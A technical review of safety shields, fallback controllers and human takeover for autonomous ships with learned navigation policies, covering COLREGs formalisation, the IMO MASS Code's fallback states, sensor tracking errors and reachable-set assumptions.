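Each ten-second step in which a stand-on vessel failed to hold its course and speed counted as a violation, so a single encounter could add several. Rewarding the policy for following the COLREGs reduced violations by only about 15%, while the shield eliminated them.

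The evidence that shielding prevents collisions is strong for the constructed encounters. Each kind of policy made 6,000 voyages, covering 600 test encounters with each of ten seeds. The plain policy collided nearly 190 times, and the shielded policies never did. The recorded encounters provide little evidence on collisions because the unshielded policies collided only twice in 490 voyages.

Adding the shield after training nearly halved how often the policies reached their goal in the constructed encounters. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the forced manoeuvres took the ship into situations that were rare or absent in training. The policy trained with the shield did almost as well as the unshielded ones. It also spent 6% of steps in emergency mode, compared with 10% for the policies that received the shield after training.

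### What "provable" covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that the statechart follows the formal rules in their order of priority, and that every action permitted in each mode complies with those rules. Like the proof for Simplex designs, this one holds for any policy, but it relies on five assumptions:

- The ships are on the open sea, with no land, fixed obstacles or traffic lanes.
- There is exactly one other ship, and both are power-driven.
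- One's own ship moves exactly as the model predicts.
- The shield has the other ship's exact position, heading and speed.
- No encounter is already under way at the start.

The model lets the ship change its rate of turn instantly. The tanker Lee simulated for the turning-circle barriers had a steering lag of about 100 seconds, much longer than the 40 seconds the shield allows for a turn of 20 degrees. A shield for such a ship would need a different model and would probably have to act earlier.

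The proof holds even if the other ship disobeys the COLREGs. The shield predicts that the other ship will hold its course when the shielded ship must give way, and the emergency mode can take over if it does not. However, the emergency rule only requires the shielded ship to carry out an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed, and it defines that manoeuvre as whatever the emergency controller does. The ship would therefore comply even if the controller steered it into a collision, so the absence of collisions is a measured result and not part of the proof. Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge that they cannot verify that the controller minimises risk, because the COLREGs do not specify what minimising risk means.

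The proof also does not show that a compliant action always exists. The search for a give-way manoeuvre can end after 200 seconds without finding a verified one. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the parameters by hand to make the rules satisfiable, for instance so that the shield detects an encounter early enough for the vessel to finish giving way before an emergency begins. They suggest that theorem provers could check such settings but leave the proof to future work.

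The assumption of perfect measurements may be the easiest to relax. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) calculate a range for the robustness score instead of a single value. They first measure how waves disturb a real vessel, then run many simulations with similar disturbances to find where another ship might be in the next few seconds. If the whole range is above zero, the encounter is present with a stated probability. If the range includes zero, it is unclear from the measurements whether the encounter is present. In simulations and in tests with vessels 1 and 2.6 metres long, the method gave more reliable warnings than ordinary temporal logic or a common risk measure, especially in waves. It detects head-on and crossing encounters but does not choose a manoeuvre, so a shield would still need to search for one itself.

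### When the other ship does not give way

Rule 17 is the hard case that the formal rules cover best, because they specify when a stand-on vessel must stop holding its course. Suppose two container ships, each moving at 5 metres per second, are crossing at right angles and will collide. The shield assigns the give-way and stand-on roles seven minutes before impact. Under the published limits, the emergency mode begins a little under five minutes before impact, when each ship is about 1.4 kilometres from the crossing point.

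The emergency mode starts at a sensible time, just after the 130 seconds that the formal crossing rule gives the other ship to turn. But the other ship could still avoid the collision by itself at that point, so Rule 17 only permits the stand-on vessel to act, whereas the emergency mode requires it to.

The manoeuvre itself is more doubtful. Under Rule 17(c), a stand-on vessel acting at this stage of a crossing must not turn to port for a ship on its port side, if circumstances allow. Here the other ship is to port and the point behind its stern is further to port, so the controller would turn the wrong way. If the other ship gave way late by turning to starboard, the two would turn towards each other. The simulations could not reveal this problem because the other ship never gave way. A designer could add Rule 17(c) to the emergency controller, but the controller would then need another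 way to pass clear.

### Three ships with conflicting duties

The COLREGs assign duties between pairs of ships. A ship being overtaken must hold its course for the overtaking ship. If a third ship is crossing from starboard, that same ship must also turn to give way. A shield that masked actions for each pair separately would leave the ship being overtaken with no permitted action.

Krasowski and Althoff restrict their method to two ships because a ship's duties can conflict when it meets more than one other. They argue that nobody can verify compliance in those cases until regulators say which duty comes first.

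Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, try to rank the duties as far as the existing text of the regulations allows. They place avoiding a collision above the other duties, as Rule 2(b) implies, and leave giving way and standing on unranked against each other. A manoeuvre counts as at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some duty, it does better on a more important one. If one manoeuvre meets the duty to give way, another meets the duty to stand on, and neither causes a collision, their model of the law ranks neither manoeuvre above the other.

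Each ship chooses from a list of possible tracks. The method looks for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of tracks in which no ship could do better under this ranking by changing only its own track. If there are several, a public formula picks the one with the least severe collisions and breaks ties by the best overall compliance.

Lercher and colleagues tested seven encounters of two to four ships. None of the selected combinations contained a collision, but five of the seven involved a total of 13 breaches of duty. In one encounter, three ships approached in a triangle, so each had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned to starboard, breaking their stand-on duties. An audit classed every breach as forced, meaning that the ship could not have met that duty without doing worse on another duty of equal, higher or unranked priority.

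The audit makes each breach explainable, which would help an investigator. It also shows that the law leaves much open: the triangle had 102 equilibria under the legal ranking alone, so much of the outcome depends on the formula that picks between them. When one of the three ships was a fishing vessel, there were 92. Ranking duties by type of vessel, in line with Rule 18, removed the 42 in which a power-driven ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel, leaving 50. Lercher and colleagues prove that adding priorities in this way can only remove equilibria, so a regulator could tighten the rules without making any new behaviour legal.

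Many existing systems already rank giving way above standing on, and regulators could adopt that ranking by adding a single priority. This would settle the case of the overtaken ship, but not a conflict between two give-way duties, such as when one duty requires a turn that makes the other encounter worse.

The method is further from use than the two-ship shield. Each ship commits to its whole track before the encounter begins, and the ships exchange proposed tracks by radio or another link. A crewed ship would not take part in that exchange. In the largest test, the method compared nearly 165,000 combinations of tracks, and the count grows exponentially with the number of ships. None of the ships had a learned policy.

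### Fog

In restricted visibility, Rule 19 replaces the roles in the table. When ships cannot see each other, neither stands on, and both must act to avoid a collision. A ship that detects another by radar alone should avoid turning to port for a ship forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that ship, and should avoid turning towards a ship abeam or further aft. If it hears a fog signal from ahead, it must slow to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision.

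The formal rules of Krasowski and Althoff omit Rule 19, which covers restricted visibility. So do those of Lercher and colleagues, who assume good visibility. Using the two-ship shield in fog would be worse than having no rule for fog, because if the other ship approached from port, the shield would mask every action except holding course and speed, even though Rule 19 requires the ship to act.

Much of Rule 19 would be easy to formalise, because the forbidden turns depend only on bearings. Deciding when the rule applies is harder. Porathe points out that the COLREGs do not define restricted visibility by any distance, and that the term refers to what people can see. An autonomous ship may have infrared cameras that work better than the human eye. Fog also comes in banks, so a ship in clear air may be approaching one that is hidden. He suggests comparing radar with camera images, since a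 ship that appears on radar but not on camera may be in fog. That test would need thresholds, and if it gave the wrong result, the ship would follow the wrong set of duties.

### "Ample time" and good seamanship

A formal rule defines "ample time" with a number, and the choice of number has large effects. In the earlier example, a 12-knot ship meets a 10-knot ship crossing from starboard, 19 minutes before their closest approach. If the 12-knot ship turned 40 degrees to starboard at once, the two would pass 2.17 nautical miles apart. With the seven-minute limit, the shield does not register the encounter until about 12 minutes have passed, so a policy could wait that long and still comply fully with the formal rules. The same turn would then leave 0.93 nautical miles between the ships, less than half of the 2 miles that the Nautical Institute recommends in the open sea.

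Other designers have chosen very different numbers. In *Integrating rule awareness and semantic reasoning in collision-free vessel path planning*, Kougiatsos, Dhyani and Reppa (2026) take "ample time" to mean a distance of five ship lengths, or about 500 metres for their pusher-barge. The ships in the example would cover that distance in about a minute. Dietrich and colleagues separate head-on meetings from crossings at 10 degrees, twice the angle Krasowski and Althoff use, and would class the encounter in the gap described above as head-on.

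Porathe argues that the regulations should stay general and the algorithms should be exact. Regulations with numbers for every case would be very long and still incomplete, and courts need room to judge what was reasonable. He proposes that designers study recorded traffic in a particular area to find how much space navigators usually keep around their ships, and treat a manoeuvre as early if the ship makes it before that space is threatened. The space is larger at sea than near a port and changes with traffic density. This would give the numbers a better basis than a designer's judgement, but it would also copy local habits, some of which depart from the COLREGs.

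A ship can also act too early. Porathe notes that a computer tracking ships at very long range might predict a conflict hours before a human navigator would. If it manoeuvred then, an officer on a nearby ship might not understand the turn. A good formal rule would therefore need an earliest time for manoeuvring as well as a latest one.

The formal rules do not specify what good seamanship requires. Rule 2 requires a crew to use judgement, which the shield reduces to one test of whether the other ship could hit its own within three minutes. The shield has no rule for slowing down before a busy crossing or staying clear of a ship that is behaving oddly. Porathe observes that after an accident there is a good chance that the navigator has broken Rule 2, either by neglecting the rules or by following them for too long. Perfect compliance with the formulas would therefore be no defence against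 the charge of having followed the rules for too long.

### Changing the rules without retraining

Rules kept in a separate component are easier to read and change than rules encoded in a network's weights. Kougiatsos and colleagues keep them separate in a path planner with no learned policy. A database stores the traffic rules for each area, and the ship's satellite position determines which apply. Logical conditions assign the ship's role. If the ship must give way, an optimiser shifts its waypoints as little as possible while keeping them clear of the banks and of the line each other ship is heading along.

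They simulated a voyage from coastal waters into a Dutch inland waterway, with a head-on meeting in each. In coastal waters, both ships turned to starboard, as the COLREGs require. In the inland waterway, Dutch rules give a ship keeping to the starboard side priority over one that is not. The ship making the voyage was on that side, so it held its course and the other gave way. The ships stayed farther apart than the required minimum, but that minimum was small, with a margin of only half the vessel's breadth beyond a circle around each vessel. A few simulated meetings also cannot show how reliable the planner is.

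A shield around a learned policy could switch between sets of rules in the same way. The new set would restrict the policy's actions as soon as it took effect, so compliance with the formal rules would not depend on retraining, though performance might. In Krasowski and Althoff's tests, policies that were trained without the shield and then run with it reached their goal only about half as often in difficult encounters. A policy trained under the COLREGs could have similar trouble after a switch to the Dutch rules.

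## What takes over when the learned policy is rejected?

When a safety layer overrides a learned policy, something else has to steer the ship immediately. This could be a fixed manoeuvre, a conventional planner, an order to stop or hold position, or a human operator. None of these is safe in every situation. Stopping, the usual fallback for a factory robot, can put a ship back on a collision course with a vessel that has just turned to avoid it. A human operator may need most of the remaining time just to understand the situation. A ship therefore needs more than one fallback, and its designers have to test them in the situations where the policy tends to fail.

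### Two meanings of "fallback"

A fallback controller steers the ship in place of the policy for the next few minutes. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in 2026, uses "fallback state" more broadly, for a predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its operational envelope. The envelope describes what the ship as a whole can do and in which waters, weather and traffic. The fallback response consists of the actions for entering the fallback state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering.

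Each system on board also has its own operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it works as intended. If a system leaves its ODD but the ship can continue within the ship's envelope, the ship is only in a degraded state. The table applies these definitions to a ship with a learned policy.

| Event | Status under the Code | What steers |
|---|---|---|
| The shield blocks one turn and the policy picks another | Normal operation | The learned policy |
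| Heavy rain takes the policy outside its ODD, but a conventional planner can cope | Degraded state | The fallback controller |
| The radar fails and the ship can no longer stay within its envelope | Fallback state | A predefined response, such as slowing down and holding position |
| A thruster then fails and the ship cannot hold position | Beyond the fallback state | A contingency plan, such as anchoring and calling a tug |

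What takes over depends largely on how the designers define the envelope. If they define it assuming that the learned policy is always available, losing the policy puts the ship straight into a fallback state.

Paragraph 8.4 of the Code sets conditions for fallback states but does not prescribe a particular one. Designers should define the response beforehand and be able to test it. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea while the ship returns to its envelope. The ship should also notify its crew and remote operators. A fallback state should not create an intolerable risk, though the Code sets no numerical limit. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time in normal operation.

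It is hard to make fallback states independent of one another. A power failure, for example, ends both holding position with thrusters and creeping ahead at low speed. Anchoring does not need propulsion, and the IMO expects the anchor to work remotely or autonomously during fallback states, but it only works where the water is shallow enough for the anchor to reach the bottom.

Other documents define "fallback" differently. JSTRA's *Risk analysis procedure for autonomous ships*, a manual from a Japanese ship research association, uses the term for any measure that reduces risk when the automation cannot work properly, including when it has left its operational design domain (ODD). A submission that satisfies one definition may therefore not satisfy the other.

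### A fixed manoeuvre or a planner

The simplest fallback controller follows a fixed rule, such as "turn 40 degrees to starboard and hold the new course". Because the manoeuvre is always the same, engineers can simulate it from a very large number of starting points, and other navigators will recognise it. It works well against one ship in open water, provided it starts early enough.

A fallback that turns or slows the ship becomes dangerous when other ships are in the way. DNV GL, a classification society (an organisation that writes technical rules for ships and checks that they comply), examined such a case in its 2020 SAFEMASS study for the European Maritime Safety Agency. A ship has to give way to a second ship approaching from starboard, but a third is keeping pace on the first ship's starboard side and a fourth is astern. The third ship blocks a turn to starboard, and slowing down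 may bring the fourth too close.

A conventional planner can search for a way out of such a trap, if there is one. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant With COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen et al., 2020) describes a three-layer system whose bottom layer could serve as a fallback. The top layer plans an efficient route, and the middle layer adjusts it for traffic and the COLREGs, using an efficient optimiser that sometimes fails to find a solution. The bottom layer instead evaluates a limited set of course and speed changes, which is cruder but more robust. It also handles emergencies, such as a ship that ignores the rules. The system avoided collisions in all three simulated scenarios, but every layer was conventional, so the study did not test the bottom one as a backup for a learned policy.

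Conventional planners have also worked on the water, within narrow limits. In *Collision avoidance for ASVs through trajectory planning*, Thyri and Breivik (2022) describe a demonstration in which an earlier planner ran a vessel from dock to dock across a Trondheim canal continuously for three hours. They consider that planner effective for very short crossings but unable to follow the COLREGs in more general traffic.

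Their newer planner controls when the ship turns. It normally penalises any departure from the planned track, but lowers the penalty during a chosen window so that the ship makes one clear turn in good time. A fallback controller cannot time the turn this way, because the safety layer determines when that controller takes over.

A planner fails along with the policy if both use the same faulty radar track. It also has to account for water depth as well as traffic, since a turn that avoids a ship may lead onto a shoal. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) describes a planner that consults a model of collision and grounding risk while the vessel is moving, fast enough for real-time use. Its search also produces a map of each risk, which might help an operator who has to take over.

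### Slowing and stopping

Slowing down gives everyone more time to react and makes a collision less severe. It is often the best response to uncertainty from fog or failing sensors, as long as no ship is close behind. But stopping is a poor way for a large ship to avoid something ahead.

A fallback that suits a small boat may be useless on a large tanker. The IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a 320-metre tanker, like the one Lee simulated, 1,440 metres to turn through 90 degrees and 4,800 metres to stop. Turning therefore needs less than a third of the distance, if there is clear water to turn into. Slowing steadily to a stop from 15 knots over 4,800 metres would take about 21 minutes. At 12 knots, a quarter turn with the tanker's 640-metre turning radius takes nearly three minutes, not counting its slow steering response. The hydrofoil boat that Trende and Ögren tested has a turning radius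 of 10 metres and can make the same quarter turn in about three seconds.

Small and medium-sized vessels can stop more quickly, but stopping creates a different danger because a give-way vessel plans its manoeuvre on the assumption that the stand-on vessel will hold its course and speed. In the earlier example, a 12-knot ship heading north turns 40 degrees to starboard to pass a 10-knot ship heading west, which is the stand-on vessel. Suppose the westbound ship's safety layer rejects its policy just as the other ship turns.

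| What the westbound ship does | Closest approach (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| Holds its course and speed | 2.17 |
| Slows at once to 5 knots | 1.48 |
| Stops over half a nautical mile | 0.66 |
| Stops at once | 0.27 |

If neither ship had acted, they would have passed 0.26 nautical miles apart, so an immediate stop by the stand-on vessel cancels almost all the benefit of the northbound ship's turn. The northbound ship could turn again, but its officer would first have to notice that the stand-on vessel had stopped.

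A stopped ship must still follow the COLREGs. Under Rule 3, a ship is under way unless it is at anchor, tied up or aground, so a stopped ship may still have to give way. A ship that cannot manoeuvre because of exceptional circumstances may show two red lights, one above the other, and most other ships must then keep clear. It is doubtful whether this would cover a ship whose engine and rudder work but whose software has rejected the learned policy.

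### Holding position

A stopped ship drifts with the current. In a 2-knot current it moves about 600 metres in ten minutes, which may be enough to reach a bridge or the next lane of traffic. To hold its position, it needs thrusters that can push it in any direction. Many ferries and offshore vessels have them, but most large cargo ships do not.

Holding position can be the wrong fallback, even for a vessel that does it perfectly, because the vessel may be in the wrong place. For *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) asked at least 11 people to judge possible manoeuvres in each of 40 harbour scenes. The scenes showed a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. Some were real, while in others the researchers had used AI to add the fire or the sign. At least 60% of the judges had to accept holding position for it to count as acceptable,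 and they did so in only 45% of the scenes. Taking the track furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50%, but was among the best choices in only 13%.

The researchers chose scenes in which the right action depends on what an object means, so these percentages do not describe ordinary traffic. They do show that stopping and waiting is not a neutral default. A vessel beside a burning boat should move away, and one that stops in a narrow channel forces other ships to manoeuvre around it.

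### Handing over to a person

A human operator can recognise situations that nobody programmed for, so handover is attractive when the automation cannot interpret what is happening. Handover is safe only if the operator has time to understand the situation before acting.

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 ship's captains how long they need to reach the bridge and be ready to decide after a junior officer calls them. The captains reported an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. More experienced captains did not report shorter times. In the most stressful calls the captains remembered, they had needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 available. These figures are based on memory and a small sample, and some emergency estimates were as high as ten minutes.

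Three minutes would be too long in some of the encounters described earlier. In the crossing of two 175-metre container ships, the shield's emergency mode began when each ship was about 1.4 kilometres from the crossing point. At 5 metres per second, a ship covers about 870 metres in 2.9 minutes, so the captain would take over with about 530 metres left, less than the nearly 790 metres that the IMO's standards allow such a ship to turn through 90 degrees. An automatic manoeuvre would therefore have to begin before the captain took over.

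An operator in a remote control centre may take over faster because they don't have to walk to the bridge. Christensen and colleagues cite first experiments with highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeover requires more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 32 people took control of simulated vessels. They did worse with 20 seconds instead of 60, with three vessels to supervise instead of one, and without decision support.

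Remote operators also lack a colleague who can brief them. In the stressful situations that Wróbel and colleagues collected, captains rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 cases, but the bridge's alarms and messages as effective in only 18. DNV GL considered a centre where one bridge operator supervises three ships. It judged a manoeuvring failure close to other traffic to be one of the most critical cases, because the operator then has the least time and the most to do. While the operator deals with that ship, the other two go partly or wholly unsupervised.

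One DNV GL proposal is for the other ships to automatically enter a minimum risk condition, an industry term for much the same thing as a fallback state. If that condition means stopping, a fault on one ship could leave three ships stationary, possibly in busy water. DNV GL also recommends that a last-resort condition not depend solely on an operator.

The data link can also fail. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote navigation on inland waterways and concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson ran an emergency exercise on an uncrewed river ferry that included a lost link, a fire, a person overboard and an evacuation. Professional rescuers took part with a simulated remote operator, and the exercise exposed problems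 with communication, coordination, situational awareness and physical access to the ferry.

### A complete handover on the water

In five harbour tests by Christensen and colleagues, an alert made a small research vessel start a fallback manoeuvre, which kept it safe until an operator ashore took over with a joystick and docked it. A vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text, chose the manoeuvre from up to 15 short tracks that other software had checked for open water. If the model gave no usable answer, the vessel held its position.

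The sequence worked in all five runs, although the model took about 30 seconds to choose. The vessel moved at only 1 knot during the manoeuvre, a speed at which it would travel about 15 metres in that time. The researchers raised each alert by hand, so the runs show that a handover can work, but not how often a vessel would need one or whether it would detect the need itself. Published counts of fallback activations and takeovers on ships in regular service would be much stronger evidence.

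How the joystick took over also matters. At first, the vessel combined the automation's full command with half of the operator's. It then gradually reduced the automation's share to zero and raised the operator's to full strength. The transition is smooth if the two commands agree. But if the operator pushes equally hard in the opposite direction, the automation prevails at first, and the two commands cancel out a third of the way through the transition. That may be harmless at 1 knot, but a faster vessel could lose valuable seconds.

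### Switching back and forth

Phan and colleagues tested a rover with separate thresholds for taking control from the policy and for returning it, an arrangement called hysteresis. On a ship, the fallback might take over when the predicted distance at closest approach (DCPA) falls below 1 nautical mile and return control only when it rises above 1.5. Eriksen and colleagues use separate entry and exit conditions for each COLREGs role. Their system must class an encounter as safe before it can assign a new role.

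Hysteresis does not stop a slower cycle that the fallback can cause. In the crossing example, the fallback turns the northbound ship 40 degrees to starboard, which raises the DCPA to 2.17 nautical miles. That is well above the release threshold, so the policy regains control and turns the ship north again towards its destination. If this happens after one minute, the DCPA falls to 0.38 nautical miles and the fallback has to take over again, so the ship weaves, in breach of Rule 8.

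The release test should therefore use the course the policy proposes next. In this example, the ship must stay on its new course for nearly ten minutes before it can turn north again and still pass 1.5 nautical miles clear. A policy with a memory, like the one trained by Müller and colleagues, must also keep receiving observations during those ten minutes. Otherwise its memory of the encounter would be out of date when it resumed control.

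### When the fallback is worse than the policy

Switching reduces collisions only if the fallback fails less often than the policy would have failed in the same situations. A complete invariance proof ensures this, but without one, both failure rates have to be measured.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship has 10,000 encounters and its safety layer rejects the policy in 500 of them. The policy would have collided in 20 of the 500 and the fallback collides in 1%, or 5, so switching prevents 15 collisions. The designer then makes the layer act earlier, partly to satisfy Rule 16, and it rejects the policy in 2,000 encounters. Most of the extra rejections are false alarms, so the policy would have collided in only 22 of the 2,000. If the fallback still collides in 1%, or 20, switching prevents only 2 collisions.

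Simple fallbacks can also choose worse actions than learned components. In the harbour scenes, the best model that Christensen and colleagues tested chose an acceptable manoeuvre in 68% of cases, compared with 45% for always holding position. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap slightly. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire within a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

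A designer could let a learned model choose among fallback manoeuvres that conventional software has already checked, as in that study. Safety would then depend on the checks, which in that study used only a single camera image and a margin measured in pixels. A larger ship would need checks based on real distances and on its ability to turn and stop.

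## Which assumptions must hold at sea for the guarantee to hold?

A safety layer's guarantee holds only if the layer detects every relevant object, has positions and speeds within known bounds, and makes correct assumptions about what other vessels may do. The layer also needs an accurate model of the ship's own motion, checks that finish on time, and software that matches the mathematics. If any condition fails, the ship may still avoid a collision, but the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers can often compensate for uncertainty by requiring a larger distance from other vessels, though in a narrow channel this can leave the ship with no permitted manoeuvre. A larger distance also does not help if the sensors have missed the other ship.

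### Detecting the other ship

Barrier filters and predictive filters both work from a list of detected ships. If a ship is missing from the list, either filter will accept a command that steers straight at it.

Larsen and Mathiassen (2026), in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, tested tracking software on real traffic, using a radar and a lidar on an uncrewed vessel. The radar reached 1,612 metres but scanned less than once a second and had a 65-degree blind sector astern. The lidar scanned ten times a second but was reliable only up to 50 metres. When the software assumed that both sensors detected vessels equally well everywhere, it lost vessels that the radar had detected.

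The software used a detection probability of 40% for every scan, so each scan that did not detect a vessel multiplied that vessel's weight by 0.6. About twelve lidar scans fell between radar scans, enough to cut the weight to 0.6¹², or about 0.002, of its earlier value. A vessel 500 metres away, far beyond the lidar's range, could therefore almost disappear from the list before the next radar scan. The table gives the results on a standard tracking score with a maximum of 100.

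| Sensors and assumptions | Score |
|---|---|
| Radar alone | 74.3 |
| Radar and lidar, assumed to see equally well everywhere | 42.0 |
| Radar and lidar, with the actual coverage of each | 80.1 |
| The same, with false-detection rates that also vary | 81.4 |

The second sensor made tracking much worse until the researchers described its coverage correctly. The correction needs no new hardware, but engineers must repeat it for each installation. The results come from only two recorded sequences, so they show how severe the failure can be but not how common it is.

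Near the shore, tracking software usually ignores everything on land so that it doesn't track buildings. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) describes how this could endanger an autonomous ferry approaching its dock. If a moored vessel starts to move, the ferry may not detect it until the vessel is well clear of its berth. The paper proposes using a precise map that leaves out anything that could move, so that the software also tracks moored vessels.

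More sensitive detection produces more false alarms. In *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter* (2026), a camera above a marina in Cyprus produced 26,316 possible detections, and a classifier rejected 44% of them. Such a system can mistake waves, foam and reflections for boats. A safety layer that reacted to every possible detection would intervene constantly, but a stricter classifier might reject a real boat.

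### Errors in position and speed

Even if the sensors detect a ship, small errors in its estimated course matter when the layer has to predict far ahead. In the earlier crossing example, the two ships would pass 0.26 nautical miles apart in 19 minutes. With an error of up to 5 degrees in the other ship's estimated course, the calculated distance can be anything from 0.08 to 0.43 nautical miles (140 to 800 metres).

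The usual remedy is to enlarge the danger zone. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) adds the worst-case errors in position and velocity, which rules out more of the ship's possible velocities. Zhang and colleagues widen their barrier similarly. Under their formula, a ship 1,000 metres away with a safety radius of 200 metres blocks a 23-degree range of directions for the relative motion. If its estimated position may be off by 100 metres in any direction, it blocks 38 degrees. In dense traffic, the blocked ranges can merge and close the gaps between ships.

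This margin is adequate only if the tracking software estimates its own error correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested cases where it does not. For up to three seconds in each simulated voyage, they delayed the measurements by two seconds and made the typical error ten times larger, while the tracking software continued to assume normal errors. The delay alone would make a vessel moving at 1 metre per second appear 2 metres from its true position, almost the full 2.2-metre safety radius.

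Policies from ordinary PPO training collided in 20.2% of these voyages when three to six other vessels were present, and policies trained to give unreliable estimates less weight collided in 8.5%. Neither group had a safety layer in this test. The results varied widely between training runs. Every voyage included the fault, so the figures do not show how many collisions it caused.

The barrier filter from the same study has its own protection against tracking software that understates its error. It estimates the actual error from the gap between predicted and measured positions, and widens the barrier if this estimate exceeds the error the software reports. This takes several measurements, so a sudden fault can affect the ship's steering before the barrier widens.

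### What another vessel might do

Most of the filters described so far assume that other ships will hold their course and speed. In the simulations by Vaaler and colleagues, the collision at Agdenes happened because another ship turned. Paine and colleagues prepare for the worst possible move by a neighbouring ship, but their proof holds only if the vessel knows that neighbour's position, heading, top speed and how fast it can turn. The vessel must also be able to move at least as fast as the neighbour in any direction, which a loaded cargo ship near a fast launch cannot do.

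A designer can represent uncertainty about another vessel's movement with a reachable set, which contains every position the vessel could occupy at a given time. If the vessel can move in any direction at up to 8 metres per second, its reachable set after 60 seconds is a circle with a radius of 480 metres.

Suppose the vessel from the barrier examples is moving at 5 metres per second along a channel 400 metres wide, 75 metres from the bank on its starboard side. It can slow by 0.05 metres per second every second, and its turning radius is 250 metres. A boat with a top speed of 8 metres per second is approaching, 650 metres further along the channel and 75 metres from the opposite bank. (The numbers are invented.) The filter requires the vessel to stay at least 100 metres from anywhere the boat could be during the next minute. The boat can travel 480 metres in that time, so at the end of the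 minute the vessel must be at least 580 metres from the boat's present position.

| Manoeuvre | Distance from the boat's present position after 60 s | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 430 m | No |
| Brake as hard as possible | 506 m | No |
| Brake and move right up to the bank | 547 m | No |
| Turn around | Needs a channel at least 500 m wide | No |

The vessel has no permitted manoeuvre, although the two would pass port to port, 250 metres apart, if both kept their course and speed. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because a stationary vessel also fails the check whenever such a boat is within 580 metres. In a busy harbour, the vessel might never be allowed to leave its berth.

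The filter would permit the vessel to hold its course if the designer assumed a tighter limit on the boat's acceleration. Krasowski and Althoff assumed that the other ship could change its velocity by at most 0.045 metres per second every second. With that limit, the boat would be within 81 metres of its predicted position after a minute, and the two would stay at least 190 metres apart if the vessel held its course. But they chose that limit for merchant ships, and a small launch can turn around within seconds. The designer can use the tighter limit only if the vessel can reliably identify the kind of boat it is meeting.

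The designer could also assume that the other vessel will obey the COLREGs, which excludes many dangerous moves. But some crews, such as those of the fast ferry Porathe described, ignore the rules, and the rules can conflict when several ships meet.

Designers have to choose between two unsatisfactory guarantees. Assuming very little about other vessels gives a strong guarantee, but the ship will often stop or turn away in ordinary traffic, and an unexpected stop can itself cause a collision. If designers instead assume that other vessels will behave as predicted, the ship can make progress, but the guarantee no longer holds when one of them does something unexpected. Better sensors help only a little, because the other vessel's navigator may not yet have decided what to do.

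### Probabilistic bounds

One compromise is a reachable set that contains most of the other vessel's likely movements. Dietrich and colleagues built such sets for model ships, using disturbances measured in about 100 runs in a laboratory pool. They fitted the smallest ellipsoids that contained 1,500 simulated trajectories, then tested the ellipsoids on another 1,500. Their statistical analysis showed with near certainty that at least 95.5% of trajectories simulated this way would stay inside the sets for the next 2.5 seconds.

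When the sets indicated a possible encounter, the ship turned about 46 degrees to starboard. In waves 2.5 to 3.5 centimetres high, this method had no collisions in eight head-on encounters. A monitor that used ordinary temporal logic had three in eight, and a TCPA-based monitor had one in ten. These results suggest that the method improves on ordinary temporal logic, but they don't show whether it is better than the TCPA monitor. Dietrich and colleagues steered the ship with a conventional controller, not a learned policy.

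A vessel can leave the predicted set and still pass safely, so the remaining 4.5% is not a collision rate. The bound applies only while conditions resemble those in the simulations. In two of 60 runs with waves, the disturbances were outside the assumed range. The other vessel's commands in the experiments came from the same distribution as those in the simulations, so the bound does not cover a human navigator who steers differently.

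Acting more cautiously does not always take longer. *pacSTL* (2025), which introduced the underlying method, compared two rules for when to turn in a head-on encounter. Runs took 142 time steps when the ship turned as soon as any predicted movement was dangerous, and 147 when it waited until all of them were. This was a single encounter with plenty of room, where an early turn does not obstruct other ships.

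### Wind, waves, current and loading

A safety layer must also predict its own ship's movements. In the barrier example, a vessel that began its tightest turn 374 metres from an obstacle passed 200 metres from the obstacle's centre. A current of half a metre per second (about one knot) pushing the vessel towards the obstacle would reduce that distance to about 180 metres. A heavier ship also takes longer to stop, so a model based on trials with an empty ship may be wrong when the ship is loaded.

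*Safe Robust Predictive Control-based Motion Planning of Automated Surface Vessels* (2025) compares planners in a simulated inland waterway. A vessel using ordinary model predictive control hit obstacles and the banks because its planner could not handle the water's flow. A vessel using a robust planner with barrier functions avoided both, but one whose robust planner had only fixed limits at the banks still touched the banks occasionally in sharp turns.

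Robust methods check what would happen under every disturbance within stated bounds. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) gives the general definition of a robust reachable set, which contains every state that a series of commands could produce under any of those disturbances. Like the widening tube of Wabersich and Zeilinger, the set usually grows with each step, so longer plans need more open water. Vaaler and colleagues left a robust version of their filter to future work.

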